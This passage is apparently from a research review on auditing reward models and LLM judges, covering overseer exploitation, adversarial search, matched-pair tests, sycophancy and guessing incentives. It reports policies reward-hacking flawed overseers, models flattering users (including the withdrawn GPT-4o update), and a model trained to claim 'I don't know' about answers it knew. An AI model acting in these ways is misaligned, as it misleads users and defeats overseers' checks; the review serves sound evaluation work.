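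In simulations of both cases, all ten training runs produced the predicted behaviour. Giving the learning procedure a correct model of the evaluator's observations and beliefs fixed the second case but not the first, because in the first the evaluator's choices were still compatible with reward functions that favour hiding errors.

"Deceptive" here refers only to the effect on the evaluator. The theorem is about the best policies under each measure, given unlimited data, and real training may stop well short of them. It doesn't establish how large the faults will be, so measuring them requires training a policy.

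### Paying a policy to exploit its overseer

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) measured what happens when a policy gets extra reward for exploiting a flawed overseer. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2, played a simplified version of the party game Codenames. It was given six good words and four bad ones and had to produce a one-word clue. A fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it hit a bad word. The true score was the number of good words the program guessed.

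The overseers were short programs that estimated this score, most of them with deliberate flaws. A "negligent" overseer ignored two of the four bad words, so it missed some of the ways a clue could go wrong. The researchers first trained policies on the overseer's score alone. They then added a bonus that was zero when the flawed overseer and a flawless one gave the same score, and grew with the difference between their scores.

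With a flawless overseer, the policy reached a true score of 3.29. Ordinary training against the negligent overseer gave a true score of 2.78, which the overseer estimated at 4.22. Adding the bonus cut the true score by more than a third, to 1.73, but lowered the overseer's estimate by only 5%, to 4.00. Even with an overseer that ignored just one bad word, a smaller bonus cut the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's estimate by about 0.05.

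Even a simple adversary had much the same effect on the negligent overseer. A program that drew clues at random and kept the one with the highest reward got an estimated score of 3.83 and a true score of 1.12.

Under ordinary training, the overseer overstated the score by about 1.4 words, but a policy rewarded for exploiting the overseer could push that to about 2.3. An auditor who looked only at ordinary training would therefore have underestimated the weakness. No developer would reward exploitation in practice, so the larger figure is a stress test result rather than a forecast. The game is also far simpler than real oversight, and the method needs a flawless overseer to compute the bonus for exploitation. Outside a toy setting, that means having trusted answers to the training questions.

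### How strong an adversary to assume

A worst-case standard that passes a checker only when no input can fool it will fail every checker, so it can't help an auditor choose between them. The FAR.AI essay reports that, to its authors' knowledge, no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem had withstood a well-resourced attack. Even a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo lost 97% of its games to an adversary trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini says that over nine thousand papers in ten years made very limited progress on the much simpler problem of stopping tiny changes to an image from fooling a classifier. He advises safety researchers to avoid problems that include this one.

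Ordinary training also exploits a checker's errors much less effectively than a determined attacker would. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) finds that a reward error usually does no harm if the answer still scores below the policy's starting average, because training moves away from that answer anyway. Some errors even help, because a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer that it already produces often, and scoring that answer too low can speed up progress towards a better one.

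They also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly matter. Suppose the checker's scores differ from the true ones only on a certain set of answers. If the starting policy gives that set a total probability of at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

then, up to training time $T$, the policy trained on the checker and the one trained on the truth never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in the probability they give to any set of answers. Here $\Delta$ is the largest scoring error and $B$ the length of the longest of the vectors that represent the answers.

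The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, where an answer rose from one in a million to over 99%, because the theorem covers a limited training time and the example assumed that training ran to its optimum. The guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. With $B = 1$, each extra unit of training time cuts the permitted starting probability by a factor of about 22,000, though training may stay safe for much longer than the theorem guarantees. The proof is also for a simplified policy that learns to answer a single question.

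The guarantee is also weak in high-stakes cases because even an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows 1% of answers to change from harmless to harmful. Keeping that share below 1 in 10,000 requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 and a starting probability a hundred times lower.

The objection is right about the absolute standard but doesn't justify going back to average accuracy. An auditor can instead assume the strongest search that the checker will face. For a checker used in best-of-16 selection, that search is a choice among 16 answers from the actual policy, repeated many times. If developers will train on the checker's scores, the auditor should train a policy against it for at least as long. If outsiders will have reasons to fool it, the auditor should hire people to try. The FAR.AI essay adds that an adversary's strength depends on its computing power and on what it can learn about the checker, from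 a rough idea of how it works to full access to its code.

| | Errors come to light in time | One accepted error does lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| **No training or selection on the scores** | Sample typical answers | Collect many high-stakes cases; search for errors if anyone has a motive to plant them |
| **Selection or training on the scores** | Sample the resulting answers, and repeat after each change | Search at least as hard as the selection or training will; then sample from the final policy |

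The rows can overlap. A team that uses a checker only to evaluate a finished model is also selecting on the scores if it abandons training runs that score badly or changes their settings. The FAR.AI essay compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set.

A benchmark score doesn't replace any of these tests. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its accuracy scores were a good guide for best-of-n selection. For RLHF, a high score was necessary but not sufficient, because the results also depended on the training setup. In *CriticHack* (2026), the reward model Robometer recognised the task a robot was performing but not which object the instruction named, so a robot could do the right thing to the wrong object and still score well. The paper recommends scoring such coherent failures alongside other attempts by the policy that the reward model will train, and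 tracking real outcomes separately during training.

How long a search result stays valid depends on how quickly policies improve. Christiano, Cotra and Xu insist on methods that work in the worst case partly because a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after AI becomes able to, perhaps with little warning. This is a reason to demand more of a method meant for all future systems than of a checker for one known policy, and to repeat the search whenever a stronger policy appears.

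A successful search proves that the checker has an exploitable error, but how much a failed search shows depends on how strong the search was. Carlini argues that if a capable adversary can't make something happen, it won't happen by chance either. But it is hard to know whether the adversary was capable. In one of Carlini's examples, researchers had published a defence for an image classifier at a leading security conference. The classifier was normally 92% accurate, and when they tested it with an attack, its accuracy on the test images rose to 100%. Carlini changed one character of the code, which reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

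## Scoring matched right and wrong answers

The easiest way to test whether a checker favours wrong answers is to give it a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The auditor doesn't need to train a model and needs only the checker's verdicts or scores. The two answers should be similar in length, style and confidence, so that correctness is the main difference between them. A few hundred pairs are enough for a rough result. With 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

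### Running the test

If the checker only accepts or rejects, each pair has four possible outcomes: it accepts both answers, neither, only the right one or only the wrong one. The true-accept rate is the share of pairs where it accepts both plus the share where it accepts only the right one. The false-accept rate is the share where it accepts both plus the share where it accepts only the wrong one. Subtracting the second from the first gives

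$$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{accepts only the right one}) - P(\text{accepts only the wrong one})$$

Pairs in which both answers get the same verdict add nothing to the discrimination score, so checkers with the same score can let through very different numbers of wrong answers. The auditor should therefore report all four shares.

If the checker gives scores, the auditor counts how often the wrong answer scores higher and reports ties separately. Leaving out ties can make a checker look much better than it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a GPT-5 judge on chatbot responses. When the judge gave two responses different scores, it agreed with the reference ranking 68% of the time. But about two thirds of the pairs were ties, and counting each tie as half right lowers agreement to 55%.

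A judge that reads both answers together may favour the answer in one position, so it should get every pair in both orders. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks. On an easy benchmark, averaging over the two orders raised mean accuracy from 69.0% to 81.5%. On LLMBar-adversarial, which is designed so that the worse answer looks better, averaging lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had partly masked a bias towards longer answers.

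To control for style, the auditor can write a plain and a polished version of each answer, then test every combination. Suppose the checker picks the right answer in 95% of pairs when only the right answer is polished, but in 55% when only the wrong one is. Moving the polish from the right answer to the wrong one then lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points. The same design works for length and confident wording. The same person or model should rewrite both answers, and someone has to check that the rewriting has not changed which one is correct.

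It also helps to test a crude rule before running the checker. On LLMBar-adversarial, always picking the shorter answer gets about 80% right, far more than the average judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram also calculate how well length predicts the preferred answer on each benchmark. Length scores 0.96 on the pairs they took from *RewardBench 2*, but only 0.52 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs. A checker could score well on pairs like those from *RewardBench 2* because of a preference about length.

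A drawback of matching is that it removes the cues that fool checkers. If a policy's wrong answers tend to be longer and more assured than its right ones, a checker could do well on matched pairs but badly in actual use. The auditor should therefore also test pairs as the policy wrote them. The wrong answers in both sets should not systematically agree with the user, because flattery needs a separate test.

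### Where the wrong answers come from

The policy's own errors are the most representative. The auditor samples several answers to each question from the policy, grades them against the hidden answer key, and pairs a right one with a wrong one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew 64 responses per problem from each of 15 models, then kept eight, four right and four wrong where possible.

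This works only for questions that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If it always fails, the right answer has to come from another model or a person, and a difference in style may reveal which answer is right. The supposed errors also need checking. Gupta and Joshi mention a study in which 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers collected from a model were correct.

Introducing an error into a correct answer is quicker and keeps length and style almost identical. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes changing the numbers in correct mathematics solutions and adding bugs to correct programs. For some of its factual questions, *RewardBench 2* uses answers from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. However, edited errors can be too easy to spot. For example, a changed number may contradict the next line of a solution. Someone who made the mistake while solving the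 problem would have carried it through.

Experts can write wrong answers containing the errors that matter most in their field, including ones their colleagues tend to miss. For example, a lawyer might remove a single exception from otherwise sound advice. This method suits high-stakes cases, but it is slow and covers only the errors the experts think of.

The choice of answer pairs can reverse the result. Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs, but 72% of the judges scored below chance on the adversarial pairs. Mean accuracy was still only 48.2% on a subset balanced for length, so length was not the only reason. Many checkers therefore prefer the worse answer when it looks better. But the benchmark's designers chose pairs to expose this preference, so the result doesn't measure how often it occurs with ordinary answers.

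### What the benchmarks find

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the checker must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The scores below come from the benchmark's 2025 paper and predate the current generation of models.

| Checker | Overall | Factual accuracy | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
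| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

The checker with the highest overall score preferred a wrong answer on about 15% of the factual questions and 22% of the mathematics ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on only 10% of the mathematics questions but on a quarter of the factual ones. The score for the relevant kind of question is therefore a better guide to choosing a checker than the average.

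The scores also depend on how the benchmark's creators decided which answers were right. For mathematics, they took a majority vote among model answers and checked every item by hand. For factual questions, they asked two language models to judge accuracy, kept the answers on which both agreed, and spot-checked the results. If both models missed the same error, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as right and rewards a checker that also misses the error.

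In Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, the open-weight judges averaged 68.4% on *RewardBench 2* and 54.5% on JudgeBench, using both answer orders. Because they judged pairs, guessing would get 50%, and the *RewardBench 2* figure is not comparable with those in the table. The best judges may do far better than these averages, but 54.5% means that a typical judge in this group could barely tell the better answer from the worse one on difficult questions.

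The same study helps explain why. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a judge's internal activations which answer people had labelled as better. On LLMBar-adversarial, the probe scored 84.6%, but 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. On JudgeBench, the probe scored only 54.8%, hardly better than the verdicts. Judges may fail there because they cannot work out which answer is right. If so, telling them to ignore style would not help.

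### Which way checkers err

Rule-based checkers that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that they had high precision (nearly every answer they accepted was correct) but often rejected correct answers. Gupta and Joshi reported precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics and a true-accept rate, the share of correct answers accepted, of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, the true-accept rate fell to 0.35 to 0.58.

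*TinyV* (2025) traces most of these wrongful rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation. In one case, the expected answer was the fraction 448/15625, and a rule rejected the equal decimal 0.028672.

LLM judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a rule-based checker with an LLM judge on 500 answers to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the LLM judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

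Gupta and Joshi report the judge's errors as 33.6% false accepts and 16.2% false rejects, but these are shares of all 500 answers. The false rejects were 81 correct answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of those. The true figure is probably higher. Cai and colleagues report that the model which wrote the answers gets about 52% of MATH-500 right. If it did the same here, the judge accepted about 70% of the wrong answers and 69% of the right ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them.

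*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A strict symbolic checker and an LLM judge graded the same 400 mathematics responses and disagreed on 59, all of which the judge accepted and the checker rejected. Some of the 59 may have been correct, because the checker wrongly rejects an answer or relies on a faulty reference in an estimated 8.7% of cases. The judge also gave credit for unfinished work, so it would favour any method that produces long partial solutions.

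The contrast is likely due to the checkers' different defaults. A matching rule rejects an answer unless it finds a match, so unfamiliar notation counts against the answer. A judge looking for mistakes may accept an answer if it finds none. Some LLM judges even accept nearly empty answers.

There are exceptions in both directions. On grade-school mathematics, *Noise-corrected GRPO* found that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Another reward model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones. On programming problems, a third reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers.

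AceMath's low false-accept rate depends on the cut-off score chosen for accepting an answer. A higher cut-off means fewer false accepts but more false rejects. The wrong answers were made by altering numbers in correct solutions, and these errors may be easier to catch than a policy's own mistakes.

Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. They conclude that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers depends on what it tests and who built it. Software tests, for example, can pass faulty programs or reject sound ones.

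For an auditor who wants few false accepts, a matching rule is generally a better choice than a judge, but it needs a reference answer and a format in which answers can be compared with it. Using a judge to recheck answers the rule rejected brings back some of the risk of false accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which recovered 59% of the correct answers on average, but about a fifth of the answers it approved were wrong.

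Proofs have no short final answer to match against a reference. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested several checking methods on ten invalid and eleven valid proofs. The baseline judges missed the planted flaws and raised pedantic objections to valid proofs. An agent that checked each step found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and approved eight of the valid ones. One of the valid proofs it rejected relied on a convention that the human expert had left unstated. With only ten invalid proofs, the agent's perfect result on them is compatible with a false-accept rate of up to about 26%.

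### Stronger models make less visible errors

A verifier that catches one model's errors may miss another's. The verifier mentioned earlier was the language model Qwen2.5-72B. In mathematics experiments by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, it caught 68% of the errors made by a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those made by a strong one, Qwen3-32B.

For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger model's errors were not simply due to harder questions. They found the same overall pattern in general knowledge and in reasoning about text, and with nearly every judge.

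They suggest that weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution is coherent but wrong. A separate LLM judge labelled the kinds of error in the solutions, and surface errors became less common as the models got stronger. This is a reason to distrust tests that use clumsy mistakes or errors from an old model.

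Judges recognised correct answers more often on easy problems, but their ability to catch errors showed no clear trend with difficulty. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results. On hard problems, 39% of rejections of correct answers involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

A judge that catches a smaller share of a stronger model's errors does not necessarily let more wrong answers through overall, because the stronger model makes fewer errors. Suppose the weak model is right 40% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both. With the detection rates above, about 34% of the weak model's accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 13% of the strong model's. The strong model's accepted answers would be better because the model itself is better. The judge would have cut its error share only from 15% to 13%, compared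 with a cut from 60% to 34% for the weak model.

A stronger judge helps in some cases. Zhou and colleagues found that models better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers. But on hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. When strong models generated the answers, using GPT-4o as the judge improved the accepted answers little more than using a 7-billion-parameter model did. These models are now old, so the exact figures don't describe current judges.

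### Good scores and poor choices

A judge can agree reasonably well with reference scores overall and still be poor at picking the best of several responses. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which a developer might consider good enough. But it chose the best response only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would make over a random choice.

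Both results are possible because some prompts get better responses than others. A judge can get a good correlation by scoring all the responses to one prompt high and all the responses to another low, but this doesn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt.

Landesberg separates the two effects. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The rest came from differences between responses to the same prompt. The overall correlation is therefore

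$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$$

The correlation within prompts was 0.27, so the last term is only about 0.06. Nearly all of the 0.47 reflects agreement about which prompts got good responses.

Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so several responses often tied for the top score, and the choice between them was random. In one of Landesberg's examples, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of the chosen response is about 0.74, no better than picking at random without a judge.

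The judge chose better responses when it compared two directly than when it scored them. Across 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the available gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%. But 500 of the pairs were easy, and choosing between two responses is simpler than choosing among four. In stricter tests with four candidates, direct comparison did not always help. The reference scores also measure the quality of chatbot responses, so the study is only indirect evidence about right and wrong answers.

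Both answers in a matched pair address the same question, so differences between prompts do not affect the comparison. But a checker that scores well on pairs can still often fail to pick the right answer from a larger set. Suppose a checker scores one in ten wrong answers above every right answer, and ranks all other wrong answers correctly. It then gets 90% of pairs right. Given one right answer and fifteen wrong ones, it picks the right answer only if it scores all fifteen wrong ones lower, which has a probability of $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%.

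Pairwise tests still help in choosing between checkers. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests reward models for sensitivity to subtle errors and style, found that models with higher scores also tended to select better answers in best-of-n selection on programming and mathematics problems. This ranks the reward models, but doesn't establish that even the best one is safe to use. For that, the auditor has to measure gap@k with as many candidates as the checker will be given in use.

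## Whether agreement and guessing score above honesty

Matched pairs put right and wrong answers on equal terms, but real conversations often don't. If a user states a mistaken belief, the wrong answer agrees with it and an honest reply has to contradict it. If a model doesn't have the answer, the honest reply is "I don't know", which the checker has to compare with guesses that might be right. A checker can reliably pick correct answers in neutral pairs and still reward agreement or guessing, so each needs its own test.

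### Corrections against convincing agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested sycophantic replies against truthful ones, using models that are now obsolete. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that humans use only ten percent of their brain, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction that explained the mistake, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the misconception. To make each sycophantic reply convincing, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

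The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that may be due to detail, since only the sycophantic reply gave reasons. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. An auditor who tested only bare corrections would therefore overstate the model's bias towards agreement.

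The 45% figure also needs caution. Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. Any "misconception" that was actually true would probably have ranked among the hardest, and preferring the "sycophantic" reply to it would have been correct. They acknowledge that the list may contain some true statements and call the dataset a proof of concept.

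Sharma and colleagues also showed the sycophantic replies and the explained corrections to crowd-workers, with five workers judging each pair. The workers tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access to check the replies. They also weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, which the researchers expected to make them more reliable.

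Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it generate 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best one. This selection made the replies more truthful, but on the hardest misconceptions the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal checker that always prefers a truthful reply would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because sometimes none of the replies was truthful. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

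Training against reward models increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) may help explain why. It proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers, which can happen even if sycophantic answers score badly on average.

For example, suppose half of a policy's answers are truthful and all score 1. The other half are sycophantic, and 90% of those score 0 while the rest score 2. A truthful answer therefore outscores a sycophantic one in 90% of pairs. By the $e^{r/\beta}$ formula given earlier, a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model ($\beta = 1$) reduces the sycophantic share from 50% to 38%, but a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.2$) raises it to 94%.

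### When users do the rating

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The account doesn't establish how much each change contributed.

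OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

The trial with users was a weak test of this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings, and a model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up should do well on those whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy in its pre-release evaluations and to block a launch over problems such as deception even when user metrics look good.

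Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how readily models take a user's side and how users rate them for it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean percentage points, since one of the human baselines is zero. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

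These results are about models. They establish that the models affirm people too readily, but not that a checker taught them to.

The team's three experiments, with 2,405 participants, are more relevant to checkers. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma based on such a post and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. Participants rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher. They also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the supportive model and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

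If developers train on ratings like these, supportive answers will have an advantage. In the imagined dilemmas, they had one even though they contradicted a clear consensus. This test is less direct than a matched pair, because a consensus about manners isn't a fact and each participant rated one kind of reply instead of choosing between two. There was also no neutral reply for comparison. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was right, so the supportive answers may sometimes have deserved their higher ratings.

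Cheng and colleagues also found that participants who received support felt 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. These figures measure effects on users, so they help an auditor estimate the harm from an accepted error but not how often a checker accepts one.

### Agreement in preference data

If people generally prefer agreement, that preference should show in the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for it in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had asked the question themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on replies to their own questions. Community Alignment used annotators from five countries. A language model graded how far each reply sided with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which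 people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

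Much of the overall preference for agreement is therefore harmless, because it occurs where the user is right. The 23.4-point preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the worrying figure. It fits the results from Cheng and colleagues, whose participants also rated replies about their own conduct. But the datasets differ in their questions, instructions and raters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of having users do the rating.

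The last two rows show no general rule that an auditor could rely on about whether the fault is worse when stakes are high. At high stakes, the preference for agreement roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, almost disappeared in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. Some of this preference was appropriate, because these rows also include valid claims.

LLM judges can acquire a similar preference from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the rubrics emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. However, the researchers had selected 20 values from thousands because they were likely to cause sycophancy. Randomly chosen values had effects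 in both directions.

To isolate the effect of agreement, an auditor can show a checker the same right and wrong answers with three versions of the question: one where the user states no view, one where they state the correct view and one where they state the wrong view. The drop in accuracy when the user states the wrong view measures how much the checker favours agreement. The right and wrong answers should have equally good explanations, and if users' own ratings will feed into training, some of the raters should hold the mistaken belief themselves.

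### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Even a checker with a perfect answer key can reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers a grader that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

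Such a grader accepts no wrong answers, so its false-accept rate is zero. It gives 0 to both a wrong guess and an honest "I don't know". Guessing still scores higher on average, because some guesses are right and wrong ones lose no points.

A penalty for wrong answers can fix this. Suppose the developer wants answers only when the model is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering beats abstaining when

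$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ reduces this to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, which doesn't match its formula.) Awarding $t$ points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer sets the same threshold.

In a high-stakes application, the penalty for a wrong answer could reflect the harm it does. If a wrong answer does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty should be 1,000 times the reward for a right answer, and the model should answer only when it is more than about 99.9% confident. Kalai and colleagues consider harm-based penalties ideal but impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

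Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Their argument about incentives proves which strategy scores best, but it doesn't measure how much benchmarks have changed any particular model.

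An unreliable checker shifts the threshold. If it accepts a share $T$ of right answers and $F$ of wrong ones, answering has an expected reward of $pT + (1-p)F$. When "I don't know" earns $c$, and $T$ is larger than $F$, answering pays if

$$p > \frac{c-F}{T-F}$$

With a perfect checker and $c = 0.5$, the threshold is 50%. With a checker that accepts 87% of right answers and 49% of wrong ones, it falls to about 3%. A developer could give "I don't know" half a point and still train a model to guess at almost everything. (The formula assumes that the checker's error rates are the same for every question.)

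### A judge that taught a model to refuse

Those two acceptance rates come from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026). In its experiment, a stricter judge, the obvious remedy for a developer, created a new problem. The experiment consisted of 814 training runs with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models had to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". They earned 1 point if the judge accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 different test questions.

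One grader, Qwen3.5-9B, was an LLM judge that had no answer key and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. At its default threshold of 50%, it accepted many wrong answers, and Llama learned to answer nearly everything. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when Yue and Vance trained it with an answer key. They therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of the answers Llama had given before training, which meant an answer needed an estimated probability above 98%. At that setting, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it had given that answer a probability of 96%.

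Before training, Llama correctly answered 12 of the training set's 17 questions about the capitals of former states, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Yue and Vance asked about former states that weren't in the training set. Llama had correctly named 187 of these capitals before training, including those of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but it now replied "I don't know" for 98% of them. It refused to answer for only about 1% of the present-day capitals it had correctly named before training.

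When Yue and Vance prevented the model from producing the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer. In these cases "I don't know" was misleading, and training had rewarded it more than a correct answer.

To test whether those twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance removed the judge from the training loop. They copied another strict judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers. When none of the twelve were rejected, Llama refused to name 31% of the former-state capitals it had known. It refused 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all twelve were. In a more lenient version, the same change raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

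The reward may partly explain this. The strict judge accepted only 44% of Llama's correct answers to the training questions, so even an answer certain to be correct earned less on average than the 0.5 for abstaining. Llama could do better only by answering the kinds of question where the judge accepted correct answers more often. On the test questions about capitals, the judge accepted 86% of its correct answers about present-day states but only 13% of those about former ones. A policy that maximises reward will always answer the first kind and always refuse the second, even though the judge accepts some correct answers to both. Llama refused even 95% of the former-state questions for which its own judge would have accepted the correct answer.

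The models' success in getting wrong answers accepted mostly did not carry over to new questions. On the training questions, judges accepted their own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Llama and Qwen had mostly memorised individual answers that their judges accepted. But the form of an answer did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A convincing style could carry over in the same way, which may be why Zhou's judge accepted more wrong answers to new questions after training.

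### Why the usual measures missed it

Developers who monitored only accuracy and the abstention rate would not have noticed the missing category. Of the 750 regular test questions, only 11 asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 would change either measure by about 1.5 percentage points, which changes on other questions could easily hide.

In the lenient version of the twelve-verdict experiment, the models that refused 5% of questions about former-state capitals abstained on 8% of all test questions, while those that refused 90% abstained on only 6%. The overall abstention rate would therefore have made the models that had mostly stopped answering questions about former-state capitals look slightly more willing to answer.

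Strict judges also affected which answers their models withheld more than how many. Across all test questions, models trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for models that abstained equally often but were trained with an answer key that also rejected correct answers at random. Llama models trained with the random rejections refused about half of the former-state capitals they had known, while those trained with the strict judges refused nearly all of them but almost none of the present-day capitals.

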